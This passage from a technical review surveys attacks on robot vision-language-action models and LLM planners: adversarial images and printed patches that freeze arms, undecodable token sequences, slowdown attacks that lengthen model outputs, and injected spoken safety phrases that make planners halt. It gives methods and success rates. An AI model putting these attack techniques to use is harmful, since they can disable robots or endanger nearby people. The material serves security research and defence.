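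*FreezeVLA* most likely tested the token-based π0-FAST. Hugging Face's *π0 fast (PI0Fast)*, a model card for a public copy, describes training by next-token prediction but lists the decoded outputs as "continuous actions". This might explain part of the confusion, though not the reference to diffusion heads. *AttackVLA* provides stronger evidence because it reports the disputed results under the name π0-FAST and shares two authors with *FreezeVLA*, who were in a position to know which model it was.

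*AttackVLA* does not independently confirm the results, however. It reports running earlier attacks with each method's released code, but all 12 of its FreezeVLA results, one for each combination of model and suite, equal the original ones, as do all 12 results for the single-prompt attack. A new run would almost certainly have differed somewhere, if only by a few images, especially with a different definition of success. *AttackVLA* also tested three other attacks on a physical Franka arm, but not FreezeVLA.

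The 59.8% figure is therefore best read as a result for π0-FAST on static images. It is not evidence that this method can freeze the original π0 or other flow-matching models.

### Does freezing keep the attack working?

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze should last because a frozen robot keeps receiving the same camera view, so the pixel changes that froze it should keep working. An attack that moves the arm in a wrong direction often changes the view, and pixel changes computed for the old view then stop working.

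This would be an advantage, because the attacker cannot recompute the image quickly enough to keep up with a moving robot that acts several times per second. With 20 prompts and 100 rounds of image optimization, each image takes 2,000 gradient computations through a model with billions of parameters, not counting the search for synonyms.

The argument is most convincing for a camera mounted on the arm or on a moving base, in a scene where nothing else moves. With a fixed camera, a wrong movement changes only the part of the picture that shows the arm and the objects it touches. A frozen robot's view also varies, because people walk past, the light changes, and sensor noise differs from frame to frame. The arm is usually moving when the attack begins, so the first frozen frame may not be the one the attacker used to compute the changes. On OpenVLA, the middle token of each dimension can also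 command a slow drift, which would change the view further. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much variation in the view the attack can tolerate.

An attacker who can rewrite every frame can more simply feed the policy the same manipulated frame repeatedly, so that the view stays constant whatever the arm does. This would work equally well for an attack that makes the arm move the wrong way, at least if the model has no other information about the arm's position. The self-sustaining effect of freezing therefore matters mainly for an attacker who overlays fixed pixel changes on a live video feed.

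### An earlier attack on a navigation agent

Some policies can stop for good after one wrong prediction. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) attacked such a policy in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, nine months before FreezeVLA. Their target, HAMT, follows written directions through 3D scans of buildings. At each step it either moves to a neighboring location or chooses STOP, which ends the episode. STOP resembles the "terminate" action of RT-1 and RT-2, since the policy gets no further observation from which to correct the mistake.

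Yang and colleagues changed the colors of one object in the building, such as a sofa, a cabinet or a television, rather than the camera image. The attacker has white-box access and a 3D model of the building but does not know the agent's route to the attacked location or, as in FreezeVLA, the instruction. The attack may change color values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 19 times FreezeVLA's limit, but only on that object. The object fills at least 40% of the frame in at least one of the 36 pictures that make up the panorama at the attacked location.

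The experiments used two sets of directions, Room-to-Room (R2R) and RxR, which has longer routes and instructions. The table shows the percentage of times the agent stopped when it reached the attacked location.

| Dataset and episodes | Altered object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| R2R, used for the optimization | 98.28 | 1.80 |
| R2R, validation | 80.70 | 1.97 |
| R2R, test | 75.98 | 0.98 |
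| RxR, used for the optimization | 46.05 | 13.68 |
| RxR, validation | 33.04 | 13.91 |
| RxR, test | 25.20 | 14.17 |

The test rows are the most informative. Yang and colleagues used the validation episodes to choose the best version of each altered object, so the validation rates are somewhat too high. The test episodes also have instructions and routes that are new to both the attack and the navigation model. On R2R, the attack still stopped the agent in three quarters of the test episodes, compared with 1% for the original object.

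On RxR the same method raised the stop rate by only 11 points, even with twice as many rounds of optimization. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the routes the agent learned from. RxR routes average about 10.5 steps, and the attack is meant to cause a stop after four to six. R2R routes end after about six steps, so an agent trained on them has often learned to stop at that point. If this explanation is right, a stop command is harder to trigger unusually early in a route. The same might hold for a robot arm whose training data contain "terminate" only after a finished task, but nobody seems to have tested this.

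Variety during optimization also helped in a related experiment, where the altered object was meant to lead the agent along a route the attacker chose. The agent reached the attacker's destination in 12.9% of test episodes when the optimization used one instruction per route and in 19.0% when it used three.

Yang and colleagues tested this attack only in simulation. They did not build a physical object with the altered colors, and they leave open whether such an attack would work in a real building.

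### Freezing during a running task

In August 2026, Han and colleagues published the kind of test that FreezeVLA lacked. Their attack places a patch in the camera's view and can target any action, including no movement. They optimize one patch over many frames and instructions, so it does not depend on a single view. They generate it with a diffusion model so that it looks like an ordinary picture, which is less conspicuous than colored noise. The attack aims to make the model output normal action values, so forbidding a premature end-of-sequence token would not block it.

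Han and colleagues ran complete LIBERO episodes, in which each action changed the next image, and measured the share of steps that matched the target. OpenVLA output no movement in 25.0% of steps without an attack, in 82.0% on average under a white-box attack (61% to 99% across the suites), and in 67.3% on average with a black-box patch. Each figure comes from one run of 100 episodes per suite.

Even under the white-box attack, the arm still acted in almost a fifth of its steps, roughly once per second at OpenVLA's usual speed, yet every attacked episode failed. The 25% also matters for detecting a freeze. An alarm that reacts to individual no-ops would go off constantly in normal operation, so a monitor would have to look for long runs of them. Wang and colleagues worry that people could mistake a frozen robot for one on standby, but occasional small movements would make that mistake less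 likely.

Without seeing the model's parameters, the black-box attacker submits images with candidate patches and compares the returned actions with the target action. By default this takes 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 per patch. An attacker could hardly send that many queries to a robot in someone else's factory unnoticed, so they realistically need a separate copy of the model or access to it through an online service. With these patches, OpenVLA failed 86.0% of its tasks. An ordinary picture in the same place also raised its failure rate, from 23.5% to 39.5%, so some of the failures come from having something unfamiliar in view.

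Han and colleagues also report a 79.3% failure rate for black-box patches in what they call the physical setting. Those trials also took place in simulation. They call the setting physical because they optimized the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with real-world data, BridgeData V2, before testing it on versions trained for LIBERO. A patch can therefore transfer between related models, so private fine-tuning may not protect a robot.

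π0-FAST failed every task under both white-box and black-box attack. The effect of a patch depended strongly on its size: on OpenVLA, patches that covered at most 1% of the image did little, while patches covering 2% caused failure in 77% of episodes and those covering 5% in 99%. Cleaning up the image gave little protection. Under the strongest compression that Han and colleagues tried, OpenVLA still failed 90% of its tasks.

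Han and colleagues then printed a patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is direct evidence that a printed image can freeze a physical robot, but they do not report how often the attack worked. The robot had a single fixed camera, so the trial did not test whether a patch would stop an arm whose camera moves with it. It is also unclear whether a frozen arm would keep hold of an object. The attack's objective gives the gripper only a fifth of the weight it gives to movement through space, so the arm could stop while its gripper opens.

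The arm recovers quickly because freezing leaves the scene mostly as it was. The policy can often pick up where it left off, unless the task had a deadline or the arm stopped while pressing on something. Recovery is harder after attacks that cause wrong actions. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that these actions move the robot and the objects around it, and that the policy must continue from this altered state even after the patch is gone. For example, a cup that rolled off the table will still be on the floor.

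An attacker can also stall a robot without manipulating an image. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes an attack that places physical obstacles where they leave the arm little room to complete its task. The attacker needs to know the robot's geometry but nothing about its policy. One obstacle lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 34%, and five prevented success entirely. The attacked policies often slowed near an obstacle, drifted into it, and then oscillated or got stuck. The experiments included π0.5, which generates its motion by flow matching, so a model without an end-of-sequence token can also stall.

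## Action sequences that cannot be decoded or arrive too late

A robot can also stall because the tokens its VLA predicts do not decode into any motion, or because the motion is ready only after the robot has run out of commands. Both happen in normal operation, and an attacker who controls the camera image or places text in the scene may be able to cause them on purpose. Researchers have measured attacks that slow down vision-language models, but the claim that an attacker could cause undecodable output is an inference from how the decoder works.

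### Why some FAST sequences do not decode

A decoder is a total function if it turns every possible token sequence into an action chunk, and a partial function if some sequences produce nothing. Liu and colleagues call the first property total decodability and list it as one of three requirements for a good action tokenizer, along with strong compression and a meaningful order of tokens. FAST lacks this property, whereas binning has it because every token stands for exactly one number.

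The cause is byte-pair encoding, which packs a varying number of frequency coefficients into each token. One token may stand for a single coefficient and another for five. If token $i$ expands to $n_i$ coefficients, a chunk of $H$ timesteps and $D$ dimensions decodes only if

$$\sum_i n_i = H \times D.$$

A robot controller needs an exact number of values, but the policy chooses each token by its probability, which does not guarantee that number. A chatbot has no such requirement, because a sentence can continue whether the next word has one letter or ten.

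For example, an arm might move in two dimensions, forward (x) and height (z), with four steps per chunk. The decoder then needs eight coefficients, ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest and alternating between x and z. If the right motion raises the hand by 10 mm per step while it swings a few millimeters forward and back again, the coefficients are 0, 40, 16 and five zeros, ignoring normalization and rounding. The policy should output three tokens that expand to (0, 40), (16) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), for a total of 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 coefficients.

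Now let the policy replace the first token with one that expands only to (40). Seven coefficients remain. If the software fills the gap with a zero at the end, the values land in these slots:

| Slot | Correct | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| x, frequency 0 | 0 | 40 |
| z, frequency 0 | 40 | 16 |
| x, frequency 1 | 16 | 0 |
| z, frequency 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining four slots | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient for frequency 0 equals a dimension's total displacement over the chunk. The hand should end up 40 mm higher with no net forward movement, but after padding it moves 40 mm forward and rises only 16 mm. The value meant for height is now applied to forward motion, and a value meant for a brief swing now produces a lasting rise.

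Padding would have restored the chunk exactly if the error had instead shortened the last token from five zeros to four. But the software cannot tell the two cases apart, because seven coefficients do not show which one is missing. Truncating a sequence that is too long has the same problem. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the decoding error as a safeguard and consider it better to halt with a no-op than to execute a chunk with shifted coefficients. This works only if the no-op commands zero motion, which a row of normalized zeros may not do.

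The safeguard only catches errors that change the number of coefficients, so a wrong token that expands to the right number decodes without an error and produces a wrong motion.

### Provoking invalid sequences

An attacker who can make a policy output undecodable sequences could stop a robot without eliciting a no-op or a stop command. This is an inference from the work of Liu and colleagues, who studied tokenizer performance and did not test attacks.

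Such an attack would have an easier target than a freezing attack that needs one particular token, because it would succeed with any substitution that changes the number of coefficients, at any position in a chunk of dozens of tokens. Forbidding the outputs that usually encode inaction would not prevent it.

However, the model generates the rest of the chunk after the wrong token and may still reach the right total by chance. A decoding failure also makes the robot lose only one chunk, so the attack has to succeed at nearly every prediction.

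An early end-of-sequence token can cause the same failure by leaving the decoder with too few coefficients. Wang and colleagues' freezing images made a model, probably π0-FAST, output this token. If it was π0-FAST, their images already provoke invalid sequences on individual frames. Whether an arm would then stand still depends on the software's fallback, which their test did not include.

Undecodable output can cause problems even without an attack. Liu and colleagues report that a policy using the FAST tokenizer did not decode consistently on a real arm and moved too aggressively. It placed a ball in 8 of 20 trials and stacked cups in 6 of 20, while a policy using their own tokenizer, which always decodes, succeeded in 16 of 20 on both tasks. They do not report what share of chunks failed to decode, so the difference may have other causes.

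Their policies were also small, with four transformer layers, and their FAST policy completed 23.0% of tasks on LIBERO-10. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained VLA with FAST and reached 91.2% on the same suite. A well-trained model therefore seems to produce valid sequences for most ordinary images, so an attacker could not rely on invalid ones occurring without an attack.

Decoding failures are easier to notice than malicious no-ops, which can look like ordinary no-ops. The software detects every failed decoding immediately, so an operator could count the failures and investigate when they cluster.

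A total decoder turns every action sequence into some motion, so an attacker cannot cause a decoding failure. However, the robot then also executes corrupted sequences, with no decoding error to warn of the corruption.

### How far one wrong token reaches

Dong and colleagues point out that when a tokenizer compresses a whole chunk of actions, one wrong token can affect several of them. They do not measure this effect, but for FAST it follows from the cosine transform, in which each coefficient contributes to every timestep.

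The ActionCodec2 tokenizer releases actions one by one. Each token describes a relative motion for one step or a few neighboring steps. This narrows the immediate effect of an error, but each position still builds on the previous one. A 30 mm error in one step shifts the rest of the planned path by 30 mm unless the policy receives feedback in time to correct it.

The tokenizer allows such feedback within a chunk. In simulations with randomly changed payloads, damping and friction, a policy that received the robot's state after every action completed 79.0% of tasks, compared with 64.7% for one that received it only at the start of each chunk. This shows that feedback helps a policy correct deviations, but Dong and colleagues altered only the physics and left the tokens intact, so the test did not measure how well the policy would withstand an attack.

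How much a token change moves the arm also depends on the decoder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, compared three ways of encoding 16 timesteps in 14 tokens with 256 possible values each. They changed one token at a time by 1, 2 or 4 values and calculated the gain

$$G = \frac{\lVert \hat a(z+\delta) - \hat a(z) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert},$$

where $z$ is the token sequence, $\delta$ the change and $\hat a$ the decoded chunk. For changes of 4 values, the average gain was 0.0337 with a cosine transform and 0.0431 with a small neural decoder. Across the three sizes, the neural decoder amplified errors 26.5% to 30.3% more than the two linear methods.

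These numbers are small because the changes were small. With a linear decoder, the effect grows in proportion to the change, so a jump across all 255 values would move the chunk by about 8.6 on average. This is slightly more than the distance of 8 that results from moving one dimension from one end of its normalized range to the other at all 16 steps, so a single token can redirect an entire chunk.

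Task scores did not reveal this sensitivity. The policy with the neural decoder completed 82.7% of the tasks it had trained on, which falls between the 80.0% and 86.2% for the linear methods. Yang, He and colleagues left out byte-pair encoding, so every sequence in their test decoded. A full FAST tokenizer adds the risk that the number of coefficients will change.

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *X-Tokenizer*, tested stability in the opposite direction, from actions to tokens. They added random noise to recorded actions, encoded them again and compared the two token sequences using the word error rate. This is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens divided by the length of the original sequence, so it can exceed 1 if there are many insertions.

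| Tokenizer | Noise with standard deviation 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.313 | 0.899 | 1.445 |
| 256 bins | 0.454 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| RDT2 VQ | 0.325 | 0.439 | 0.549 |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.526 |

At the lowest noise level, FAST was as stable as X-Tokenizer. When the noise doubled, FAST's error rate rose almost fivefold, because byte-pair encoding began to group the changed coefficients differently and the sequence length changed. The other three tokenizers keep a fixed length, which limits the number of edits.

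This does not show that FAST policies are easier to attack, because the noise was added to the actions before encoding, whereas an attacker changes the image from which the policy predicts tokens. If two similar motions can have very different token sequences, an attack could also change many tokens without changing the motion much. A policy trained on inconsistent token sequences could still be less certain of its next token and easier to push toward another, but Kang and colleagues did not test this. They use their own tokenizer only during training. The robot then runs on a flow-matching head, so there are no action tokens for an attacker to corrupt.

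### Late actions without an attacker

A token-based model needs time for every token. Liu and colleagues measured small policies on a data-center graphics card with the LIBERO tasks. Their tokenizer needed 8 tokens and 27 milliseconds per chunk, FAST on average 44 tokens and 114 milliseconds, and binning 224 tokens and 517 milliseconds. The times fit a simple formula fairly well:

$$T \approx 8\text{ ms} + 2.4\text{ ms} \times L,$$

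where $L$ is the number of tokens. The absolute values will be higher for a VLA with billions of parameters, but the proportional growth remains. An attacker who increases $L$ increases the delay.

Simulations often hide such delays because the simulated world pauses until the next action is ready. Dong and colleagues instead ran LIBERO on a 20 Hz clock that didn't pause and sent zero motion whenever no action was available. The model with FAST completed 92.8% of tasks when the simulator waited, but 35.9% on the running clock. On their real Franka arm, the model took 607 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a decoded action, about nine control periods at 15 Hz.

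In a second comparison, which used the paper's own tokenizer, the same trained model completed 91.0% of tasks when it released each action immediately and 73.1% when it held all actions until the chunk was complete. The delay alone lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points. Researchers who test a slowdown attack in a simulator that waits for the model's actions would therefore find no loss of performance, however long a real robot would stand idle.

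### Attacks that lengthen the output

Attackers can suppress the end-of-sequence token rather than trigger it early, so that the model keeps generating until it reaches a preset limit. Early work on this attack targeted models that describe images.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, computed barely visible pixel changes that made the descriptions longer. Their main objective is to minimize the average probability of the end token over all $N$ positions of the output:

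$$\mathcal{L}_1(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\text{EOS}}(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the manipulated image and $f_i^{\text{EOS}}$ is the probability that the model ends its output at position $i$. This objective is hard to achieve alone, because the model is very likely to stop once a description reaches its natural end. Gao and colleagues therefore added two objectives that make the text depart from its usual course. One makes the model less certain about each token, and the other increases the variety of its internal states across the output.

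Across four models, outputs became on average 7.87 times as long on one image collection and 8.56 times as long on another. Computing time rose roughly in proportion to output length. The main attack requires white-box access, and the models, which include BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, are now old.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) achieved a similar effect without any knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker sees only the finished answer and uses its length as a score. A search first finds image patches that produce long answers, and a second step makes them less conspicuous. The patches covered at most 5% of the image.

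A few months earlier, Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, used readable text instead of pixel patterns. The attacker places a sign showing a demanding hypothetical problem where the camera can see it. A model that should only decide how to drive then reasons at length to reconcile the problem with the real scene before it answers. The table gives the time per answer relative to the same scene without an attack.

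| Attack | Model | Relative latency |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoPatch | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1.47 |
| ChronoPatch | BLIP-Large | 1.48 |
| ChronoPatch | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 |
| ChronoPatch | InternVL3-8B | 3.93 |
| ChronoPatch | Three commercial services | 1.82 to 2.29 |
| Printed sign | Gemma3-27B | 2.03 |
| Printed sign | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.06 |
| Printed sign | Kimi-VL | 4.74 |

The highest ChronoPatch value depends on the experiment's token limit as well as the attack. InternVL3's answers averaged 1,022 tokens with a limit of 1,024, so a lower limit would have reduced the delay and a higher one might have increased it. The delays in the commercial models are hard to attribute to answer length alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 2.29 times as long to produce answers that were only 37.6% longer. Hidden reasoning or changes in server load might explain the rest of the delay.

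Two defenses partially countered ChronoPatch. Penalizing repeated words shortened the manipulated answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3, but it also changed 94 of 100 ordinary answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. Stopping when the text became repetitive shortened the manipulated answers by 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3.

A robot would be a harder target for this method than an online service. Xing and colleagues optimize a separate patch for each image, which took about 960 queries per image on Qwen3-VL. A moving camera produces a new image several times per second, and their tests do not show that a patch keeps working when the view changes.

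The sign is more practical because it has to be readable but doesn't have to match a particular frame. Han, Wu and Chen developed four texts with Gemma3 and tested them on 3,000 new road images. Every text slowed every model, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. The highest factor was for Gemma3 itself, and the highest for models not used in development was 3.11. Random text of a similar kind had almost no effect, so the slowdown depends on the sign's content.

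The physical test used a sign printed on A3 paper and placed about 1.9 meters from a camera on a small robotic vehicle. The vehicle stood still in an office, and the test measured only how long the models took to answer. The attack therefore still works when printed and viewed through a real camera, but its effect on a moving robot is unknown. The models also wrote ordinary text rather than action tokens. A VLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts might be vulnerable in the same way, but one that outputs only actions has no reasoning to prolong.

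### From delay to distance

In one example from Han, Wu and Chen, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in the scene and 47.7 seconds with the attack text, a difference of 39.5 seconds. Multiplying a delay by a speed gives the distance covered in the meantime:

| Delay | Mobile robot at 0.5 m/s | Person walking at 1.5 m/s | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 ms (one control period at 15 Hz) | 3 cm | 10 cm | 0.9 m |
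| 607 ms (FAST on a Franka arm) | 30 cm | 91 cm | 8.4 m |
| 39.5 s (attack text instead of random text) | 20 m | 59 m | 549 m |

A robot covers these distances only if it keeps moving while it waits. Many arms hold their position when commands run out, but people nearby can keep moving. Someone 90 cm from the arm when the camera took its picture could be touching it 607 milliseconds later, when the arm starts an action planned for an empty space.

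A model that needs eight seconds under harmless conditions is far too slow to steer a car, so the last row does not show that a sign could make a car drive half a kilometer blind. Such a model could at most give occasional instructions to a faster controller, and the delay would leave that controller following an outdated instruction.

Gu and colleagues argue more generally that the slowdown factor alone does not determine whether a system fails. Failure also depends on how much spare time the system has, whether the slow step makes everything else wait, whether delays accumulate, and what the system does when a result is late.

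The less spare time a model has to compute the next action chunk, the smaller the slowdown needed to make the robot wait. Suppose an arm executes 0.8 seconds of motion while the model computes the next chunk. If the computation normally takes 750 milliseconds, roughly the time π0-FAST needs, a 7% slowdown uses up the remaining 50 milliseconds and the arm has to wait. If it normally takes 27 milliseconds, it can take about 29 times as long before the arm has to wait.

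### Limits on length and what they leave open

Some decoders use a fixed number of tokens or steps, so an attacker cannot make them run longer. OpenVLA always outputs seven tokens per action, Liu and colleagues' tokenizer uses eight per chunk, and π0 takes ten flow-matching steps. None of them needs an end-of-sequence token to stop, so suppressing it has no effect. This conclusion is based on their design, not on an attack test. It also applies only to the action decoder. The rest of the system may still take a variable amount of time, for example if the model reasons in words first or shares its processor with other programs.

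The protection could weaken if developers let the model set the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement because simple motions require fewer tokens than complex ones. An attacker could then force the model to generate the maximum number every time, but if that maximum were eight, the chunk would still take only 27 milliseconds.

FAST uses a variable number of tokens per chunk, but a valid chunk never needs more tokens than it has coefficients, because every token expands to at least one coefficient. One second of motion for a seven-dimensional arm at 15 Hz has 105 coefficients and takes 29 tokens on average. A limit of 105 tokens would accept every valid chunk and keep the slowdown of token generation below a factor of four. For the two-armed robot, with 700 coefficients and 53 tokens on average, the same rule would still allow a slowdown by a factor of about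 13.

Suppressing the end token of a FAST policy would probably both delay the output and give it too many coefficients to decode, so the robot would wait for an action chunk it could not use.

Gu and colleagues separate latency attacks from denial of action, such as freezing, because most latency attacks force some stage of the computation to process more items than usual, such as tokens or reasoning steps. They call this intermediate-work amplification. A FAST policy whose chunk lacks one coefficient would count as denial of action, since it takes the normal time but produces no motion.

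The distinction matters for defense because a timer detects a slow model but not a policy that outputs no-ops on time. Checking the answers may miss a latency attack, since a delayed answer can be correct. Gu and colleagues propose work budgets against amplification and stress that a budget must limit the work entering a compute-heavy stage, not just the results leaving it. If a model has already generated 1,000 tokens, shortening the chunk afterwards saves no time.

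Han, Wu and Chen also recommend limits on tokens and computing time. When a model approaches its limit, the system can force a short answer or switch to a smaller model. This bounds the delay, but the robot still needs a useful action to execute. If the fallback is a no-op, an attacker who triggers the timeout at every prediction still freezes the robot.

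## Stopping a robot with false safety warnings

An attacker who cannot alter the camera image may still stop a robot with a few spoken words. In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal described such an attack, called semantic denial of service. A safety phrase of one to five tokens enters the transcript of the robot's microphone audio, and the language model that plans the robot's actions stops the robot because the phrase reads like a real alarm. Unlike FreezeVLA, the attack uses ordinary words and needs neither optimization nor access to the model. It also doesn't make the planner break any rule, since developers want a robot to stop when someone warns it of danger.

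Chatbots have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that exploit false positives in a chatbot's safety filter to make it block a user's legitimate requests.

### A function, not a motor command

Steinberg and Gal's planner receives a picture of a household scene, an operator's instruction and a log of transcribed audio. The attack tries to make the planner call "stop", one of its 25 functions, and does not involve action tokens. Gong and colleagues note that language models usually do a robot's planning, while VLAs both plan and choose movements.

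Words may have much less effect on a VLA that moves the arm itself. *DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change mid-task, reports that a policy often kept moving when the instruction switched to "remain still", even after fine-tuning on that instruction. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to grasp it anyway. The arm may therefore keep moving if a developer implements the planner's "stop" by passing "remain still" to a VLA.

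In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to hold its arm still and keep its gripper command consistent when it breaks off a prohibited task, so that the robot doesn't drop what it is holding. They recorded no physical incidents in their LIBERO tests.

Some models have a token for stopping on request. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot whose vision-language model can begin its answer with a halt token in an emergency. The developers made some of the training examples by inserting a user's "Stop!" at a random point in a recorded movement. Someone shouting "Stop!" when there is no danger could trigger the same token.

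### How the planners were tested

Steinberg and Gal tested Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B with seven system prompts. They count all seven as defenses, but one is an ordinary household-assistant prompt that serves as the baseline. The warning reached the planner as audio from an unknown speaker, as audio labeled as coming from a verified operator, or inside the operator's own text message. Each trial contained one to three warnings.

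An image generator produced the scenes, and the warnings entered the audio log directly as text. The experiments involved no loudspeaker, microphone, speech recognition or physical robot, so the claim that a $5 speaker would be enough is plausible but untested. Most trials also consisted of a single decision.

### Orders work better than reports of danger

With the baseline prompt, the models halted for 9.6% to 40.4% of the injected phrases, compared with less than 0.5% of trials without a warning. Results varied far more between phrases than between models. The table gives averages over the four models and all seven prompts. "Any disruption" also includes alerting a person and only acknowledging the warning.

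| Content of the warning | Planner stopped (%) | Any disruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit order that the robot must stop | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| The single word "stop" | 16.1 | 38.1 |
| Overheating | 15.7 | 52.1 |
| Smoke | 5.8 | 48.6 |
| Gas leak | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| Hand caught in a mechanism | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Child in danger | 2.6 | 27.7 |
| Structural crack | 1.5 | 38.6 |

The planners responded mostly to commands to stop. They halted for a trapped hand or an endangered child in fewer than 5% of trials.

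Steinberg and Gal suggest that a false warning works better if the hazard's absence can't be seen on camera. They contrast overheating with a chemical spill, which rarely stopped the planners. The other phrases don't fit this pattern well. For example, warnings of a gas leak, which is invisible, and of smoke, which is visible, had almost the same effect.

The effect of a warning also depended on how it reached the planner. Warnings in the audio log stopped the planner in 8.1% to 14.1% of trials, but the same words in the operator's text message did so in only 2.2% to 4.4%. The planners apparently treated the audio log as a sensor reading, so an anonymous voice influenced them more than the robot's own operator did.

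### Two different warnings against one repeated

In a further experiment, Steinberg and Gal combined the six most effective phrases. The table shows how often each planner stopped, in percent.

| Warnings | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| Same phrase twice | 75.0 | 69.4 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Two different phrases | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
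| Same phrase three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Three different phrases | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |

The highest stop rate in the study, 98.3%, comes from three different phrases at a single decision. Averaged over the models, adding a second phrase raised the stop rate from 61.8% to 82.5% if it differed from the first and lowered it to 56.5% if it repeated the first. Steinberg and Gal state that different phrases work two to eight times as well as a repeated one, but for two phrases, the factors in this table are only 1.0 to 2.0.

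Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the planner treats different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Combining a hazard with an order to stop did work slightly better than combining two orders (31.3% against 28.0%), and the gap grew with three phrases (45.3% against 37.6%). The planners' written reasons also fit this explanation, since 63.0% mentioned at least two kinds of signal after different phrases, compared with 46.1% after repetition. But the required output format puts the action before the reasoning, so these reasons may be justifications for a choice already made.

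Steinberg and Gal also tested four-turn conversations in which the planner could see its earlier answers. With the baseline prompt, Qwen stopped in 87.0% of the attacked turns and InternVL in 78.2%. They compare this with single-decision rates of 28.2% and 17.6% and conclude that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective. However, with the same prompt, the five strongest phrases alone stopped Qwen in 84.0% of single decisions. If the conversations used mainly strong phrases, the choice of phrases would explain most of the apparent increase on Qwen.

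### Disruption without a stop

A planner can fail to make progress even when it doesn't stop, so Steinberg and Gal also report a disruption rate, the share of trials that end in a stop, a false alert or only an acknowledgment. The next table compares the prompts on the five most effective phrases, with results averaged over the four models.

| What the prompt tells the planner about audio warnings | Stopped (%) | Any disruption (%) |
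|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (baseline) | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Slow down and ask the operator if the scene looks normal | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| Reason through a list of checks first | 22.0 | 42.3 |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7 | 40.9 |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 |

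The last two prompts prevent most stops but leave a disruption rate of about 41%. The three-warning rule is also flawed, because an attacker can give three warnings and a frightened bystander may shout only once.

Some of the disruption occurs without an attack. Without any warning, Gemini's disruption rate was 4% to 18%, depending on the prompt, and InternVL's was about 3%. Qwen's was much higher. When told to ignore audio, Qwen stopped in 10% of attacked trials but was disruptive in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 points of that 98% to the attack, which implies a rate of 66.5% with no attack and means that the defensive prompt caused more disruption than the attack did. However, the highest baseline they report for Qwen is 59.8%.

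The measure also counts some sensible behavior as disruption, such as alerting a person to a possible gas leak. False warnings of a gas leak rarely made a planner stop, but they had the highest disruption rate, 59.0%.

### Is safety training the cause?

Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training causes the models to stop, using a version of Qwen3-VL-32B edited to remove internal directions linked to refusing harmful requests. The edited model stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the final stage of safety training is not the immediate cause, and that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions. This fits the finding that orders work better than reports of danger.

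The test covers only one model, and the editing method targets refusals. Stopping for a warning is a different behavior, which safety training could have shaped in other ways. The edited planner was also barely usable, because with most prompts it chose disruptive actions in 65% to 95% of trials even without an attack.

### Why a prompt cannot tell true alarms from false ones

Steinberg and Gal's central argument starts from the fact that the planner receives a transcript and not the sound itself. An attacker can use exactly the words that a bystander would use in an emergency. If the camera image is also the same, the planner has the same input in both cases and must respond in the same way:

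$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{real warning}) = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{false warning}) = \pi(\text{stop} \mid w, v, p),$$

where $w$ stands for the words, $v$ for the image and $p$ for the system prompt. A developer who rewrites $p$ changes both probabilities together, so a prompt that suppresses false alarms suppresses real ones.

The results are consistent with this. When the prompt told the planners to ignore audio, all four responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. The prompt may not be the only cause, since reports of danger rarely stopped the planners even without that instruction.

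The best a planner can do with identical inputs is to weigh the costs. Let $r$ be the probability that a warning is real, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real one and $S$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice if

$$r > \frac{S}{S+M}.$$

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the planner should stop whenever $r$, the probability that a warning is real, exceeds about 1%. But an attacker can lower $r$ by sending false warnings. With 200 false warnings for every real one, $r$ falls to 0.5%, and ignoring all warnings becomes the better policy. A persistent attacker can thus turn a robot that stops too often into one that ignores real warnings, whether the planner or an annoyed owner makes the change.

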